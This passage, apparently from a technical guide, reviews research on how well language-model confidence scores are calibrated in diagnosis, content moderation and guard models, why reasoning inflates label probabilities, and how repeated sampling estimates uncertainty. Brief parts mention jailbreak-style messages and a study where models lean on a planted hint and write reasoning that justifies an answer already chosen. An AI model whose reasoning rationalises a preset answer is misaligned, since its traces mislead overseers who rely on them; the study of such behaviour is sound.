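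### Diagnoses from hospital records

The *pre-test probability* of a disease is the chance, before a diagnostic test, that a patient has it. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, tried to get this probability from Mistral-7B-Instruct and the chat version of Llama 3 70B. They turned the vital signs and laboratory results of 660 hospital patients into text and asked whether each patient had sepsis, an arrhythmia or congestive heart failure, with "A. Yes" and "B. No" as the options. Physicians had established the true diagnoses by reviewing the charts.

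The probability of "Yes" was always between 0.323 and 0.337. Its average AUROC was 0.499, and that of a percentage stated in words was 0.509, so neither was better than guessing. Yet for sepsis the label probabilities had a lower ECE than an XGBoost classifier trained on the records:

| | Sepsis | Arrhythmia | Heart failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients with the diagnosis | 43% | 16% | 11% |
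| ECE, Mistral label probability | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| ECE, Llama 3 label probability | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| ECE, XGBoost on the records | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Gap between 0.33 and the share | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.22 |

The last row is the ECE of a program that answers 0.33 for every patient. The models' ECEs are close to it, so the models only appeared well calibrated on sepsis because sepsis happened to be fairly common in this group.

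The stated percentages were also unstable. Llama 3's estimates for heart failure had an ECE of 0.77, which implies an average estimate of about 88% for a condition that 11% of the patients had. Adding the patient's sex to the prompt lowered the ECE to 0.01.

The models' internal embeddings of the text did contain usable information about the patients. Gao and colleagues trained XGBoost on these embeddings. For sepsis, the version using Mistral's embeddings reached an AUROC of 0.71, close to that of XGBoost trained on the records themselves. But that classifier had the advantage of learning from labelled patients, including how common each diagnosis was.

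This experiment is weak evidence about chat models in general because it covers only two older models, one medical centre and prompts without examples. The range of the label probabilities is also strange. An undecided model choosing between two options should score about 0.5, while a softmax over three equal options gives one third. The paper doesn't explain the range, and the researchers may have read the scores incorrectly.

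### Later medical tests

Other models have ranked patients much better. In *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*, Bigan and Dufour (2026) gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B between 10 and 50 example patients with known outcomes, then asked them to predict death from sepsis, the spread of gastric cancer to lymph nodes, or the type of acute leukaemia in new patients. With only ten examples, AUROCs ranged from 0.78 to 0.94, and both models on average beat conventional methods trained on the same patients. Bigan and Dufour both work for a company, TinyPred. The outcomes differ from those in the hospital study, so the improvement can't be credited to the models or the examples alone.

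*SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students* tested a GPT and a Gemini model on a screening questionnaire and found good ranking but poor calibration. Their AUROCs were 0.818 and 0.834, slightly below XGBoost's 0.846. When the researchers fitted a line relating the scores' log-odds to the actual outcomes, the slopes were 0.89 and 1.04, close to the ideal of 1, but the intercepts were −0.95 and −1.21, well below the ideal of 0. A score of 50% therefore meant an actual chance of about 28% for GPT and 23% for Gemini. Because the scores were too high rather than too extreme, correcting them would take Platt scaling. Logistic regression had the same problem, with an even worse intercept of −1.39.

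Scores that tend to be high also need a higher cut-off. In *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models*, a study of predicting deaths in intensive care after a brain haemorrhage, the best cut-offs for the language models were between 0.74 and 0.88, while XGBoost's was well below 0.5.

Sometimes the score hardly varies from patient to patient. *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (2026) describes a model that gave the same confidence, 0.937, for every patient in a clinical table and was right for 68.3% of them.

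A model's written answer could instead state that the record doesn't settle the diagnosis. *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on published case reports. For example, a patient with chest pain but no clear image of the coronary arteries might have had a heart attack or a different heart condition with similar symptoms. GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 2.0, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1 classified cases as certain or uncertain with accuracies between 0.45 and 0.65. Smaller models fine-tuned on diagnostic criteria reached 0.80 to 0.90, so training can make models much better at this.

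Newer models can also state accurate probabilities when they have relevant frequencies. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) gave GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 related results and asked them to estimate success rates on cybersecurity benchmarks. Their calibration errors were between 1.6 and 4.1 percentage points. But estimating a rate from similar rates is easier than predicting what will happen to one patient.

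Label probabilities from the newest models are harder to test, because many interfaces don't return them. Among the commercial models in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026), only OpenAI's returned them.

### Guard models and content moderation

Liu and colleagues measured the calibration of nine guard models on twelve datasets. Average ECEs ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the first Llama Guard on users' messages, and from 11.4% to 28.0% on chatbots' replies. Several models gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence.

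Calibration varied greatly with the source of the text. The first Llama Guard had an ECE of 10.5% on replies written by Llama 2 and 49.4% on replies written by another model, Solar. On messages designed to get around a chatbot's safety training, WildGuard classified very well but had an ECE of 34.9%.

The researchers also gave the guards a message consisting of a single space. WildGuard assigned "safe" a probability of 99.5% and Llama Guard 2 assigned it 98.9%, while the stricter of two Aegis guards assigned it only 29.4%. An empty message is harmless, so a confident "safe" isn't a mistake, but the differences between guards show that each favours one label even without content to classify.

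A second test exposed a clearer error. The researchers asked three Llama Guard models to judge a chatbot's reply, but replaced the reply with a space. Llama Guard 3 gave "safe" an average probability of 62.9% when the user's message was harmless and 16.4% when it was harmful, even though the reply it was supposed to judge was the same in both cases.

*Contextual calibration* is meant to remove a guard's bias toward one label by dividing each label's probability by its probability for a blank input, then rescaling. If a guard gives a blank post a 24.5% chance of being unsafe, a forum post that scores 10% rises to about 26%. The method sets a blank post's score to 50%, which makes little sense on a forum where most posts are harmless. On users' messages, the method lowered the average ECE for five of six guards, usually by a few points at most, but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%.

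General chat models have the same problem. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, combined seven moderation benchmarks into about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, and read the probabilities of the answer letters:

| Chat model | Error rate | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.136 | 0.126 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.153 | 0.146 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.173 | 0.168 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.322 | 0.127 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.464 | 0.368 |

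For the first three models, the ECE is nearly as high as the error rate, so they must have given nearly every verdict a probability close to 1. OLMo has a lower ECE than GPT-4.1 mini despite being wrong twice as often, and it missed 54% of the harmful items. Four guard models tested on the same material were better calibrated on average than the chat models (an ECE of 0.13 versus 0.205). Hu couldn't calculate the ECE for the newer GPT-5.4 mini because its interface doesn't show the probabilities.

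Some recent guards are better calibrated. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports an ECE of 4.3% for a guard that returns only a label, and 1.5% after temperature scaling.

### Different policies

Moderation scores can also be wrong because the model and the people who labelled the test data have different standards for what is unsafe. In *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, Messoudi and Mansar (2026) tested models that companies offer specifically for decisions, including Jev and a version of OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna. GPT-6-Luna's ECE was 0.103 on the WildGuardMix dataset and 0.297 on Aegis. Of the Aegis messages it gave less than a 15% chance of being unsafe, 43.4% were labelled "unsafe".

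Careless or inconsistent labels are probably not the main cause of this gap. The researchers also fitted a simple classifier to 2,000 labelled Aegis messages, and it had an ECE of 0.037 and an AUROC of 0.934 on new messages, so the labels followed a pattern that a program could learn. Jev ranked the messages about as well, with an AUROC of 0.936, but its ECE was 0.183, so its scores generally put worse messages higher without matching the dataset's standard for "unsafe".

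An operator can choose a cut-off without trusting the scores as probabilities. Messoudi and Mansar did this with a statistical test on labelled items, which accepts a cut-off only if there is strong evidence that the share of unsafe items below it is under a chosen limit. With the limit itself as the cut-off, which would be safe if the scores were calibrated, the unsafe share exceeded the limit in 42% of the cases they could measure, compared with 7.8% for cut-offs that had passed the test. But no cut-off for GPT-6-Luna on Aegis passed at a limit of 15%. The operator also has to check at least 45 of the posts left online to show with 90% confidence that at most 5% of them are unsafe, even if all 45 are harmless.

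### When moderators disagree

Suppose the forum has a large pool of moderators, and 60% of them would call the parking post a threat. The right score for "unsafe" then depends on how the operator decides the official label:

| Official label | Chance that it is "unsafe" |
|---|---|
| One moderator chosen at random | 60% |
| Majority of 5 | 68% |
| Majority of 25 | 85% |

For the same post and model, a score of 0.85 would be overconfident on a forum with one moderator per post and calibrated on a forum with panels of 25.

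Benchmarks often remove disputed posts or hide the disagreement. In one of the seven sources for Hu's benchmark, people had rated statements for toxicity from 1 to 5. The benchmark labels statements rated 4 or 5 "flag" and those rated 1 or 2 "do not flag", and leaves out those rated 3. Leaving them out makes the labels more reliable, but it removes the cases where a score near 0.5 would be most appropriate.

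Doubtful labels probably explain only a small part of the overconfidence in that benchmark. Hu had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 relabel 150 items without seeing the official labels, and each model's labels matched the official ones on roughly 94% of the items. GPT-4.1 mini's verdicts matched the official labels on only 85% of the full set. These match rates don't measure how often human moderators would disagree.

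Model error and annotator disagreement are harder to separate for judgements of tone. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) includes tests on how formal or polite a text is. In one of them, Platt scaling lowered the ECE of GPT-5 mini's stated confidence from 0.316 to 0.060, but the Brier score only improved from 0.353 to 0.249. Always stating 50% would have scored 0.250, so although the correction removed the false certainty, the corrected confidence gave almost no information about which labels were right. These figures can't show which of the two causes was responsible.

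The forum's operator can estimate how much of the Brier score comes from disagreement among moderators by having two of them label the same posts independently. If a share $q$ of the pool would call a post a threat, two random moderators disagree about it with probability $2q(1-q)$. Half of that, $q(1-q)$, is the part of the Brier score that no model can remove. If the moderators disagree on 20% of posts, even a perfect model would score about 0.10 against a single moderator's labels. If a model scores 0.24, about 0.14 of that comes from its own errors.

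## What does the label's probability mean after the model has reasoned?

Once a model has written out its reasoning, the label's probability mostly shows how clearly that reasoning points to the label. If a trace ends with "so this post is a threat", the word "unsafe" is almost certain to come next, whether or not the post is a threat. Any doubt shows up earlier, as variation between runs in the arguments the model writes, so it can't be seen in a single run.

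In a post on OpenAI's community forum titled *Thought/answer pattern while evaluating confidence from logprobs*, a developer wanted to classify news headlines with OpenAI's log-probability method, but also wanted the model to reason first because that tends to improve its answers. The developer expected the label's probability to be very high even for ambiguous headlines, because the written reasoning would already have settled the category.

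### Three probabilities for one label

Suppose someone on the forum writes "Somebody should teach number 14 a lesson about parking", which could be a threat or just a grumble. The operator turns reasoning on and runs the model on this post many times. In 70% of the runs the model concludes that the post breaks the policy, and in the other 30% that it is allowed. In every run, the label matching the conclusion gets a probability of 0.99.

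To find how often the model will answer "unsafe", we have to average over the traces:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, r)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $r$ is a reasoning trace and $y$ is the label. For "unsafe", the sum is $0.7 \times 0.99 + 0.3 \times 0.01 = 0.696$. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, build a training method on this formula, and they point out that the sum differs from the probability a model gives without thinking. *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (2025) even uses separate symbols for the two. The same post therefore has three different probabilities of being labelled "unsafe":

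| Label probability | What it depends on | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The prompt, with reasoning off | 0.55 |
| Post-reasoning | The prompt and one particular trace | 0.99 or 0.01 |
| Marginal | The prompt, averaged over all traces | 0.696 |

The direct label probability belongs to a classifier that doesn't reason. If the operator lets the model reason, gets the verdict "unsafe" and then attaches the direct probability of 55% to it, the verdict comes from one classifier and the confidence from another. The two classifiers can differ a lot in accuracy, and on some posts they will prefer different labels. The formula doesn't guarantee that the direct probability predicts errors in the reasoned verdicts, but the operator could use labelled posts to test whether it does.

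A label probability of 0.99 after reasoning means that if the model continued from this exact trace a hundred times, about 99 of the continuations would give the trace's own conclusion. The marginal label probability is how often the model will choose the label when it starts from the prompt, which is usually what people mean when they ask how sure a model is. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) likewise notes that a single reply shows only one trace, whereas the relevant uncertainty is over answers after combining many traces. Nobody can add up every possible trace, so the marginal has to be estimated from repeated runs. Like any measure of what the model will choose, it can be a poor guide to correctness.

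A standard identity for variances shows how much of the uncertainty a single run hides. If $p_r$ is the probability of "unsafe" after trace $r$, and $m$ is the marginal, then

$$\underbrace{m(1-m)}_{0.212} \;=\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_r\left[\,p_r(1-p_r)\,\right]}_{0.010} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_r(p_r)}_{0.202}$$

The left side is the total uncertainty about which label the model will give. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains after a trace ends, and the second is the uncertainty caused by differences between traces. In this example, the label's probability at the end of a trace reflects only about 5% of the total uncertainty.

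### Why a single run can't be corrected

Rescaling with labelled examples doesn't recover the missing 95%. Suppose another post is an obvious threat, and 99% of its traces reach that conclusion. Nearly every run on that post also ends at 0.99, and rescaling can't separate posts with the same score.

The probability of the whole reply doesn't help either. *PiCSAR* (2025), a method for choosing between several reasoning traces, splits its logarithm into two parts:

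$$\log p(r, y \mid x) = \log p(r \mid x) + \log p(y \mid x, r)$$

The first part of this sum measures how likely the trace was, and the second measures how likely the label was after that trace. The sum can help compare traces, but it is a poor guide to how often the model will choose a label. Any one long trace is very unlikely, and many other traces, whose probabilities the operator doesn't know, lead to the same label. The developer on OpenAI's forum also noticed that one reply contains no reasoning leading to the other categories, so there is nothing to compare it with.

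Disagreement between runs can prove that the scores are too high, even without labelled posts. If the software takes the most likely label at the end of each trace, it labels the post about number 14 "unsafe" in 70% of runs and "safe" in 30%. Each label has a probability of 0.99, but at most 70% of them can be right, so confidence on this post exceeds accuracy by at least 29 points.

A confidence score given after reasoning doesn't have to equal the marginal, however. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, distinguish two things that a reasoning model could estimate, where $c = 1$ means that the answer is correct:

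$$p_{\text{question}} = P(c = 1 \mid x) \qquad\qquad p_{\text{answer}} = P(c = 1 \mid x, r, y)$$

Before reasoning, the model can only estimate $p_{\text{question}}$, how often it will get this question right. After reasoning, it can also use its answer and the argument for it to estimate $p_{\text{answer}}$, the probability that this particular answer is right. That probability may be higher than $p_{\text{question}}$ if the argument is sound and lower if it is muddled. But averaged over all runs, correct values of $p_{\text{answer}}$ must equal $p_{\text{question}}$. For example, if the model is right in 70% of its runs, the correct value can't be 0.99 in every run.

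Finlay and colleagues work with confidence that the model states in words, which also depends on the trace. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) sampled 16 traces per question and found that stated confidence varied noticeably more between traces than between repeated estimates for the same trace and answer.

### Ranking answers about pictures

Post-reasoning scores could still be useful if wrong answers tended to get slightly lower ones. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) tested this in *The Cost of Reasoning* with four vision-language models, which are chat models that accept images as well as text. The models came from the Gemma 3, InternVL3 and Qwen3-VL families. Each answered four sets of questions about pictures, once directly and once after a prompt to think step by step. The confidence score was the probability of the answer alone, without the reasoning. Answers to the expert exam questions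 were almost always one token long, so their score is a label probability. Answers to the other questions often took two or more tokens, and the researchers multiplied those tokens' probabilities.

They measured ranking with the *prediction rejection ratio*. The software discards answers from the least to the most confident and tracks how quickly the error rate falls. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0. Unlike a raw error rate, this measure depends little on how accurate the model is. The results below are for Qwen3-VL-8B, along with a version of it that its developers trained to reason without being prompted. Accuracy is in brackets:

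| Questions | No reasoning | Prompted to reason | Trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog breeds | 0.710 (79.3%) | 0.231 (76.2%) | 0.120 (77.2%) |
| General knowledge | 0.525 (55.9%) | 0.241 (52.1%) | 0.110 (56.0%) |
| Expert exam | 0.450 (38.1%) | 0.123 (46.0%) | 0.357 (56.6%) |
| Maths | 0.432 (63.6%) | 0.219 (70.4%) | 0.011 (80.3%) |

Prompting the models to reason lowered the ranking score in all 16 combinations of model and question set, by between 0.08 and 0.64. The largest drop came from Qwen3-VL-32B on the animal breeds, where accuracy rose from 82.2% to 86.4% while the ranking score fell from 0.644 to 0.010, which is practically random. Calibration also got worse in 13 of the 16 combinations, with the ECE rising from 0.047 to 0.200 in one case.

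Welch and colleagues describe the damage as even greater in the model trained to reason. That is true for three of the four question sets, but on the expert exam this model kept most of its ranking ability and did much better than the prompted one. Its training also changed things other than whether it reasons, so the last column is weaker evidence about the effect of reasoning than the comparison within a single model.

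Reasoning can worsen the ranking and still reduce errors in use. The researchers also calculated the chance that an answer is both accepted and wrong, averaged over all possible thresholds. On the maths questions, this chance fell from 0.143 without reasoning to 0.126 with the prompt and 0.104 for the trained model, because the gain in accuracy outweighed the loss in ranking. On the animal breeds, where reasoning didn't improve accuracy, the chance roughly doubled, from 0.056 to 0.110. So better label probabilities alone aren't a good enough reason for an operator to turn reasoning off. The choice also depends on how much reasoning improves accuracy. In most of these tests, the share of repeated runs that agree ranked reasoned answers more reliably than the label's probability did.

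### The answer is already in the trace

Welch and colleagues call their explanation *implicit answer conditioning*. As a trace moves towards a conclusion, the final answer becomes easy to predict from the text alone. In one of their examples, the model has to read a measurement from a picture. The right answer is 2 inches, but the trace converges on 3, and the probability of "3" rises sharply before the model reaches its answer.

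The more often a trace mentioned the eventual answer, the higher that answer's probability tended to be, even among wrong answers. The number of mentions was a better predictor than the trace's length. Longer traces tended to go with lower confidence, probably because models write more about harder questions, so length alone doesn't explain the effect.

Such a correlation could arise because easy questions produce both repetition and confidence, so the researchers also edited the traces. They took traces from Qwen3-VL-8B that contained the model's final answer, replaced every exact occurrence of it with a mask, and recalculated the probability of the same answer. As a control, they masked the same number of random tokens instead. These are the prediction rejection ratios:

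| Condition | General knowledge | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.498 | 0.522 |
| Reasoning | 0.141 | 0.115 |
| Reasoning, answer masked | 0.475 | 0.200 |
| Reasoning, random tokens masked | 0.210 | −0.032 |

On the general knowledge questions, masking the answer in the reasoning restored about 94% of the lost ranking ability. This is strong evidence that the score had mostly measured whether the reasoning already stated the answer. But the reasoning traces averaged only about 49 tokens, so masking the answer may have been nearly equivalent to removing the reasoning altogether.

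The maths result is less clear. Masking the answer restored only about 21% of the loss. Masking random tokens made the ranking worse, so gaps in a calculation seem to do harm themselves, and 21% is probably an underestimate. A worked solution can also imply its result without printing it. If the trace contains "12 minus 9", masking the "3" removes very little information. Welch and colleagues accept that explicit mentions of the answer explain only part of the effect.

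They also tried an extreme case on 200 maths questions. After Qwen3-VL-8B had reasoned and answered, they asked it to reason further and answer again, with all the earlier text still in the conversation. The log-probabilities of the first answers were clearly below zero, but after one repetition they were close to zero, which means probabilities close to 1. The model had become more likely to repeat itself, not more accurate. An operator who asks "are you sure?" in the same conversation and reads the new label probability will therefore learn almost nothing about the post.

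### Scores from models that judge text

The same narrowing occurs in text-only tasks. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied models that judge the quality of other models' replies. In one setting, the judge gives each reply a score from 1 to 9, and the reply with the higher score wins. The researchers compared the winners with human preferences on the RewardBench and MT-Bench benchmarks.

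A judge's score can be the most likely digit or the average of all nine digits, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the judge gives one reply a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and gives another reply 90% and 10%. The most likely digit is 7 for both, so they tie. The averages are 7.4 and 7.1, so the first reply ranks higher. If the judge reasons first and each trace ends by arguing for a 7, both averages will be close to 7 and the difference disappears.

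On RewardBench, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores fell from about 0.8 points without reasoning to about 0.3 with it, on a scale from 1 to 9 (0.103 to 0.039 when the scale is converted to run from 0 to 1). The spread shrank in every test of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B that the researchers report.

When the researchers used the average score, judging without reasoning was more accurate in 30 of 40 comparisons across four models. Dropping the reasoning raised accuracy on RewardBench only slightly for GPT-4o, from 87.4% to 88.0% when it scored replies one at a time, and more for Llama 3.1 8B, from 72.7% to 79.3%. Llama gained only 2.6 points when the researchers used the most likely digit. Much of the benefit therefore came from information in the distribution that is lost when only the most likely digit is used.

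Reasoning usually helped when the judge had to say which of two replies was better. Prometheus-2-7B, a small model built for judging, agreed with people on 75.4% of the MT-Bench pairs with reasoning and 33.4% without it. GPT-4o was an exception on RewardBench, scoring 88.6% with reasoning and 90.5% without. Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing two replies is hard for small models, so reasoning helps them more than its effect on the distribution hurts them.

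The researchers generated one trace per judgement, always choosing the most likely next token, so their figures describe the spread after a single trace. The marginal distribution may have been much wider, because other traces might have led to a 6 or an 8.

### Do wrong answers gain confidence too?

A rise in confidence after reasoning can be justified. Someone who has worked out a sum should be more confident in the result than someone who has only glanced at it. Likewise, if reasoning turns a guess at 0.30 into a correct answer at 0.99, the higher figure is an improvement. But the extra confidence is justified only if wrong answers gain much less of it than right ones.

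*Is That Your Final Answer?* (Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme, 2025) gives some support to the objection. The researchers tested two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B, on 30 competition maths problems. They let the models reason for between 500 and 8,000 tokens, then forced an answer and took its probability as the model's confidence. With more reasoning, DeepSeek-R1-32B's average confidence in its correct answers rose, even as it solved more problems. When a wrong answer lost as many points as a right one gained, accepting only answers with a confidence above 0.95 greatly improved both models' results. But at high thresholds, longer reasoning sometimes lowered the accuracy of the accepted answers, because the models had become confident enough in some wrong answers for them to pass. The size of these effects is very uncertain because the test used only 30 problems.

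In *Multiple Choice Questions*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025) gave seven models more than 15,000 MMLU exam questions, asking them once to give only the letter and once to think step by step. Reasoning raised the average probability of the chosen letter for every model, and raised it more for wrong answers than for right ones. Part of that difference is probably a ceiling effect, since right answers already had higher probabilities and less room to rise. But if the added confidence were justified, the increase would have been larger for right answers.

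A change in confidence is hard to judge when the answers change too. The researchers therefore also looked at only those questions where a model chose the same letter both times. Accuracy on these questions is identical with and without reasoning, so any change in the ECE must come from the probabilities:

| Model | All questions, direct | All questions, reasoning | Same answer, direct | Same answer, reasoning |
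|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

On the same-answer questions, the ECE rose for all seven models. Across all questions, it fell for the two GPT models because reasoning corrected enough of their mistakes to outweigh the extra confidence. So the objection is partly right for stronger models, whose label probabilities can be better calibrated after reasoning, mainly because more of their answers are right. These models date from 2024, and the five open ones are small, so the changes may differ in size for current models.

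Subjects that need little calculation fared worst. On questions about history or moral disputes, reasoning hardly improved accuracy and often reduced it, while confidence in wrong answers still rose considerably. Content moderation is probably more like these subjects than like competition maths.

A model can become more confident in an answer after reasoning that doesn't support it, as one of Fu and colleagues' examples shows. The model was asked which of four options is not a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. In its reasoning, it described all four as symptoms, including bradycardia (a slow heartbeat), and then correctly chose bradycardia as the exception. Its confidence was about ten percentage points higher than when it had answered directly.

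Welch and colleagues cut Qwen3-VL-8B's reasoning traces on the maths questions at many points and calculated the probability of the eventual answer at each one. That probability rose at almost the same rate whether the answer was right or wrong.

The ranking gets worse because reasoning raises some scores more than others, whereas an equal increase would leave the order unchanged. If direct scores of 0.90 and 0.50 both end up near 0.99 after reasoning, they are almost tied, and small differences in the wording of the reasoning traces can decide which ranks higher.

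Those small differences may still be informative. In another of Fu and colleagues' examples, a coherent but wrong argument ended with 94% on the chosen letter, whereas correct arguments usually ended above 99%. A low probability after reasoning can also mean that the trace contradicted itself or stopped without a clear conclusion. An operator could send such posts to a moderator, but the rest are not necessarily safe to automate.

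### When a trace settles on its answer

If the answer's probability rises gradually as the evidence builds up, the final figure might reflect the strength of the argument. To see when it rises, researchers stop the model's reasoning at successive points and force it to answer at each one. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) did this after every sentence of reasoning for gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and a Gemma 4 model on maths, logic and science problems.

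The probability usually jumped in a single step. For gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump in a trace was typically 4.6 times the next largest. The jump came after 13–23% of the tokens in the Gemma 4 model's traces and after 43–68% in gpt-oss-20b's. Later sentences often contained doubts about the answer or rechecks of it, but its probability hardly changed.

Scalena and colleagues then changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces. The answer stayed the same in 61% of cases when they changed 20% of the numbers before the jump, and in 95% when they changed numbers after it. The early reasoning therefore affected the answer, which supports the view that some of the confidence gained through reasoning is justified. The later checking had much less influence, so a probability of 0.99 after "let me double-check" doesn't necessarily mean the answer passed a second test.

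The researchers kept only traces in which reasoning raised the model's confidence by at least 0.5 and the model couldn't answer correctly without reasoning. Every trace they kept therefore contains a large rise in confidence, though the rise may be spread over several sentences. The selection also leaves out the easiest questions, where the answer may be settled before the trace begins.

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on MMLU questions, which mostly test recall, and on GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions. On MMLU, models forced to answer early often gave their final answer almost from the start of their reasoning, well before the text revealed it. On GPQA-Diamond, early answers were close to guessing and improved gradually as the reasoning went on. Reasoning therefore helped the models reach an answer on the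 harder questions, but on the easier ones much of it came after the model could already have given its final answer.

Early commitment does the most harm when the early answer is wrong. *The Image Still Has a Say* (Pan, Xu and Shen, 2026) examined the mistakes of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on multiple-choice questions about images. In 33.8% of these mistakes, the model had settled on its wrong option by the middle of the trace. Before any reasoning, the right option had a slightly higher average probability than the wrong one, 0.285 to 0.268. A quarter of the way through, the wrong option led by 0.285 to 0.266, and it stayed ahead to the end. The wrong option had to finish ahead because the study selected only mistakes, but the averages show that reasoning can move the model away from a better initial answer.

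In a second experiment, they left the trace unchanged and shifted some of the model's attention from the text to relevant parts of the image while it wrote the final answer. This corrected 7.2% to 17.8% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's wrong answers, depending on the benchmark, and made 1.4% to 3.4% of its right answers wrong. For the corrected answers, the image still contained evidence against the original conclusion, and the original label probability had not adequately reflected that evidence.

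The answer usually appears in the text at about the time the model becomes confident. *TERMINATOR* (Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues, 2026) aligned 3,200 reasoning traces at the first appearance of the final answer and found that token confidence rose sharply there on average. The rise was hard to see in individual traces, so an operator can't simply watch for a spike.

How early a model's confidence rises may be more informative than its final level. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary reasoning with answers that depended on a shortcut, such as a claim in the prompt that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. Confidence often started high when the model relied on the shortcut and grew more slowly in ordinary reasoning. In the high-confidence cases, the reasoning trace justified an answer the model already had. For Qwen3-4B, a score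 based on this pattern identified answers that depended on the professor's hint with an AUROC of 0.80 on maths problems and 0.71 on code.

That test detects shortcuts rather than errors in general, and models are also normally confident early on easy questions, as the MMLU results show. A forum post can contain its own hint, such as "the moderators have already approved this". An operator with an open model could cut a few traces short to see whether the verdict was fixed from the start, but would need labelled posts to learn whether early verdicts are wrong more often.

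## How can uncertainty be measured when the model reasons or returns no token probabilities?

The forum's operator can run the model on the same post several times and count how often each label comes up. This works through any interface. The share of runs that return a label estimates its marginal probability, averaged over the different reasoning the model might produce, which a single run can't show. When the model reasons before answering, this share is usually better calibrated than the label's token probability after the reasoning. But a handful of runs gives only a rough estimate, and more runs won't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time.

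### Which interfaces return log-probabilities

Anyone who runs an open model on their own hardware can read the token probabilities at every position, before or after reasoning. Some companies that host open models also provide these probabilities. Together AI returns the log-probability of each token in a chat reply, with up to 20 alternatives per position. It suggests using the log-probabilities to identify uncertain classifications and pass them to a stronger model, but warns that a confidence of 0.7 from one model doesn't mean the same as 0.7 from another.

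OpenAI is more restrictive, and with some models, such as GPT-5.4, it accepts requests for log-probabilities only when reasoning is off. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on its developer forum, a user quotes the error message for the GPT-5 series: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". The thread also shows that one way of requesting log-probabilities from GPT-5.1 returned a normal reply without them and no error.

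Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service. In 2025, it listed both log-probabilities and the temperature setting as unsupported for reasoning models, and a sample GPT-5 reply in its documentation has an empty log-probability field. Google's restrictions are less clear. When Gemini 2.0 was current, Jiri_Podivin reported in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs* that requesting log-probabilities through Google's OpenAI-compatible interface produced an error, and a reply confirmed that the interface didn't support them yet.

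According to OpenAI's developer guide *GPT-6 Astra*, users can switch reasoning off for GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra, but not for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. If the rule for GPT-5.4 also applies to the last two, they provide no label probabilities. Providers often change such rules, so an operator should send a test request before relying on log-probabilities.

### How many runs it takes

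If the model gives a label with marginal probability $p$, and the operator runs it $K$ times, the share of runs with that label has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{K}}$$

The model calls the post about number 14 "unsafe" in about 70% of runs. If the operator estimates that share from ten runs, the standard error is 0.145, so they could easily see five "unsafe" verdicts or nine. Halving the error takes four times as many runs.

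Using few runs also limits the number of possible scores. With two labels and four runs, the split can only be 4–0, 3–1 or 2–2, so every post gets an agreement rate of 100%, 75% or 50%. A moderator who wants to check the least certain posts first will find many ties.

The agreement rate is also too high on average when the model is undecided, because it always follows whichever label happened to come up more often. The last column shows this for a model that gives each of two labels half the time:

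| Runs | Possible agreement rates | Standard error at p = 0.7 | Average agreement rate when p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 0.229 | 69% |
| 10 | 6 | 0.145 | 62% |
| 50 | 26 | 0.065 | 56% |
| 100 | 51 | 0.046 | 54% |

The operator can avoid this bias by recording the share of runs that say "unsafe", whichever label wins.

If all ten runs return "unsafe", the observed share is 1 and the formula gives a standard error of zero, which understates the uncertainty. A model that returns "unsafe" only 74% of the time would still do so ten times in a row about once in twenty attempts. Ten runs therefore can't distinguish a fairly clear threat from an obvious one, whereas direct log-probabilities can distinguish 0.99 from 0.9999.

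If the interface fixes the temperature, the agreement rate reflects the provider's setting, so the operator can't compare it directly with another provider's rate.

### Counting labels or averaging probabilities

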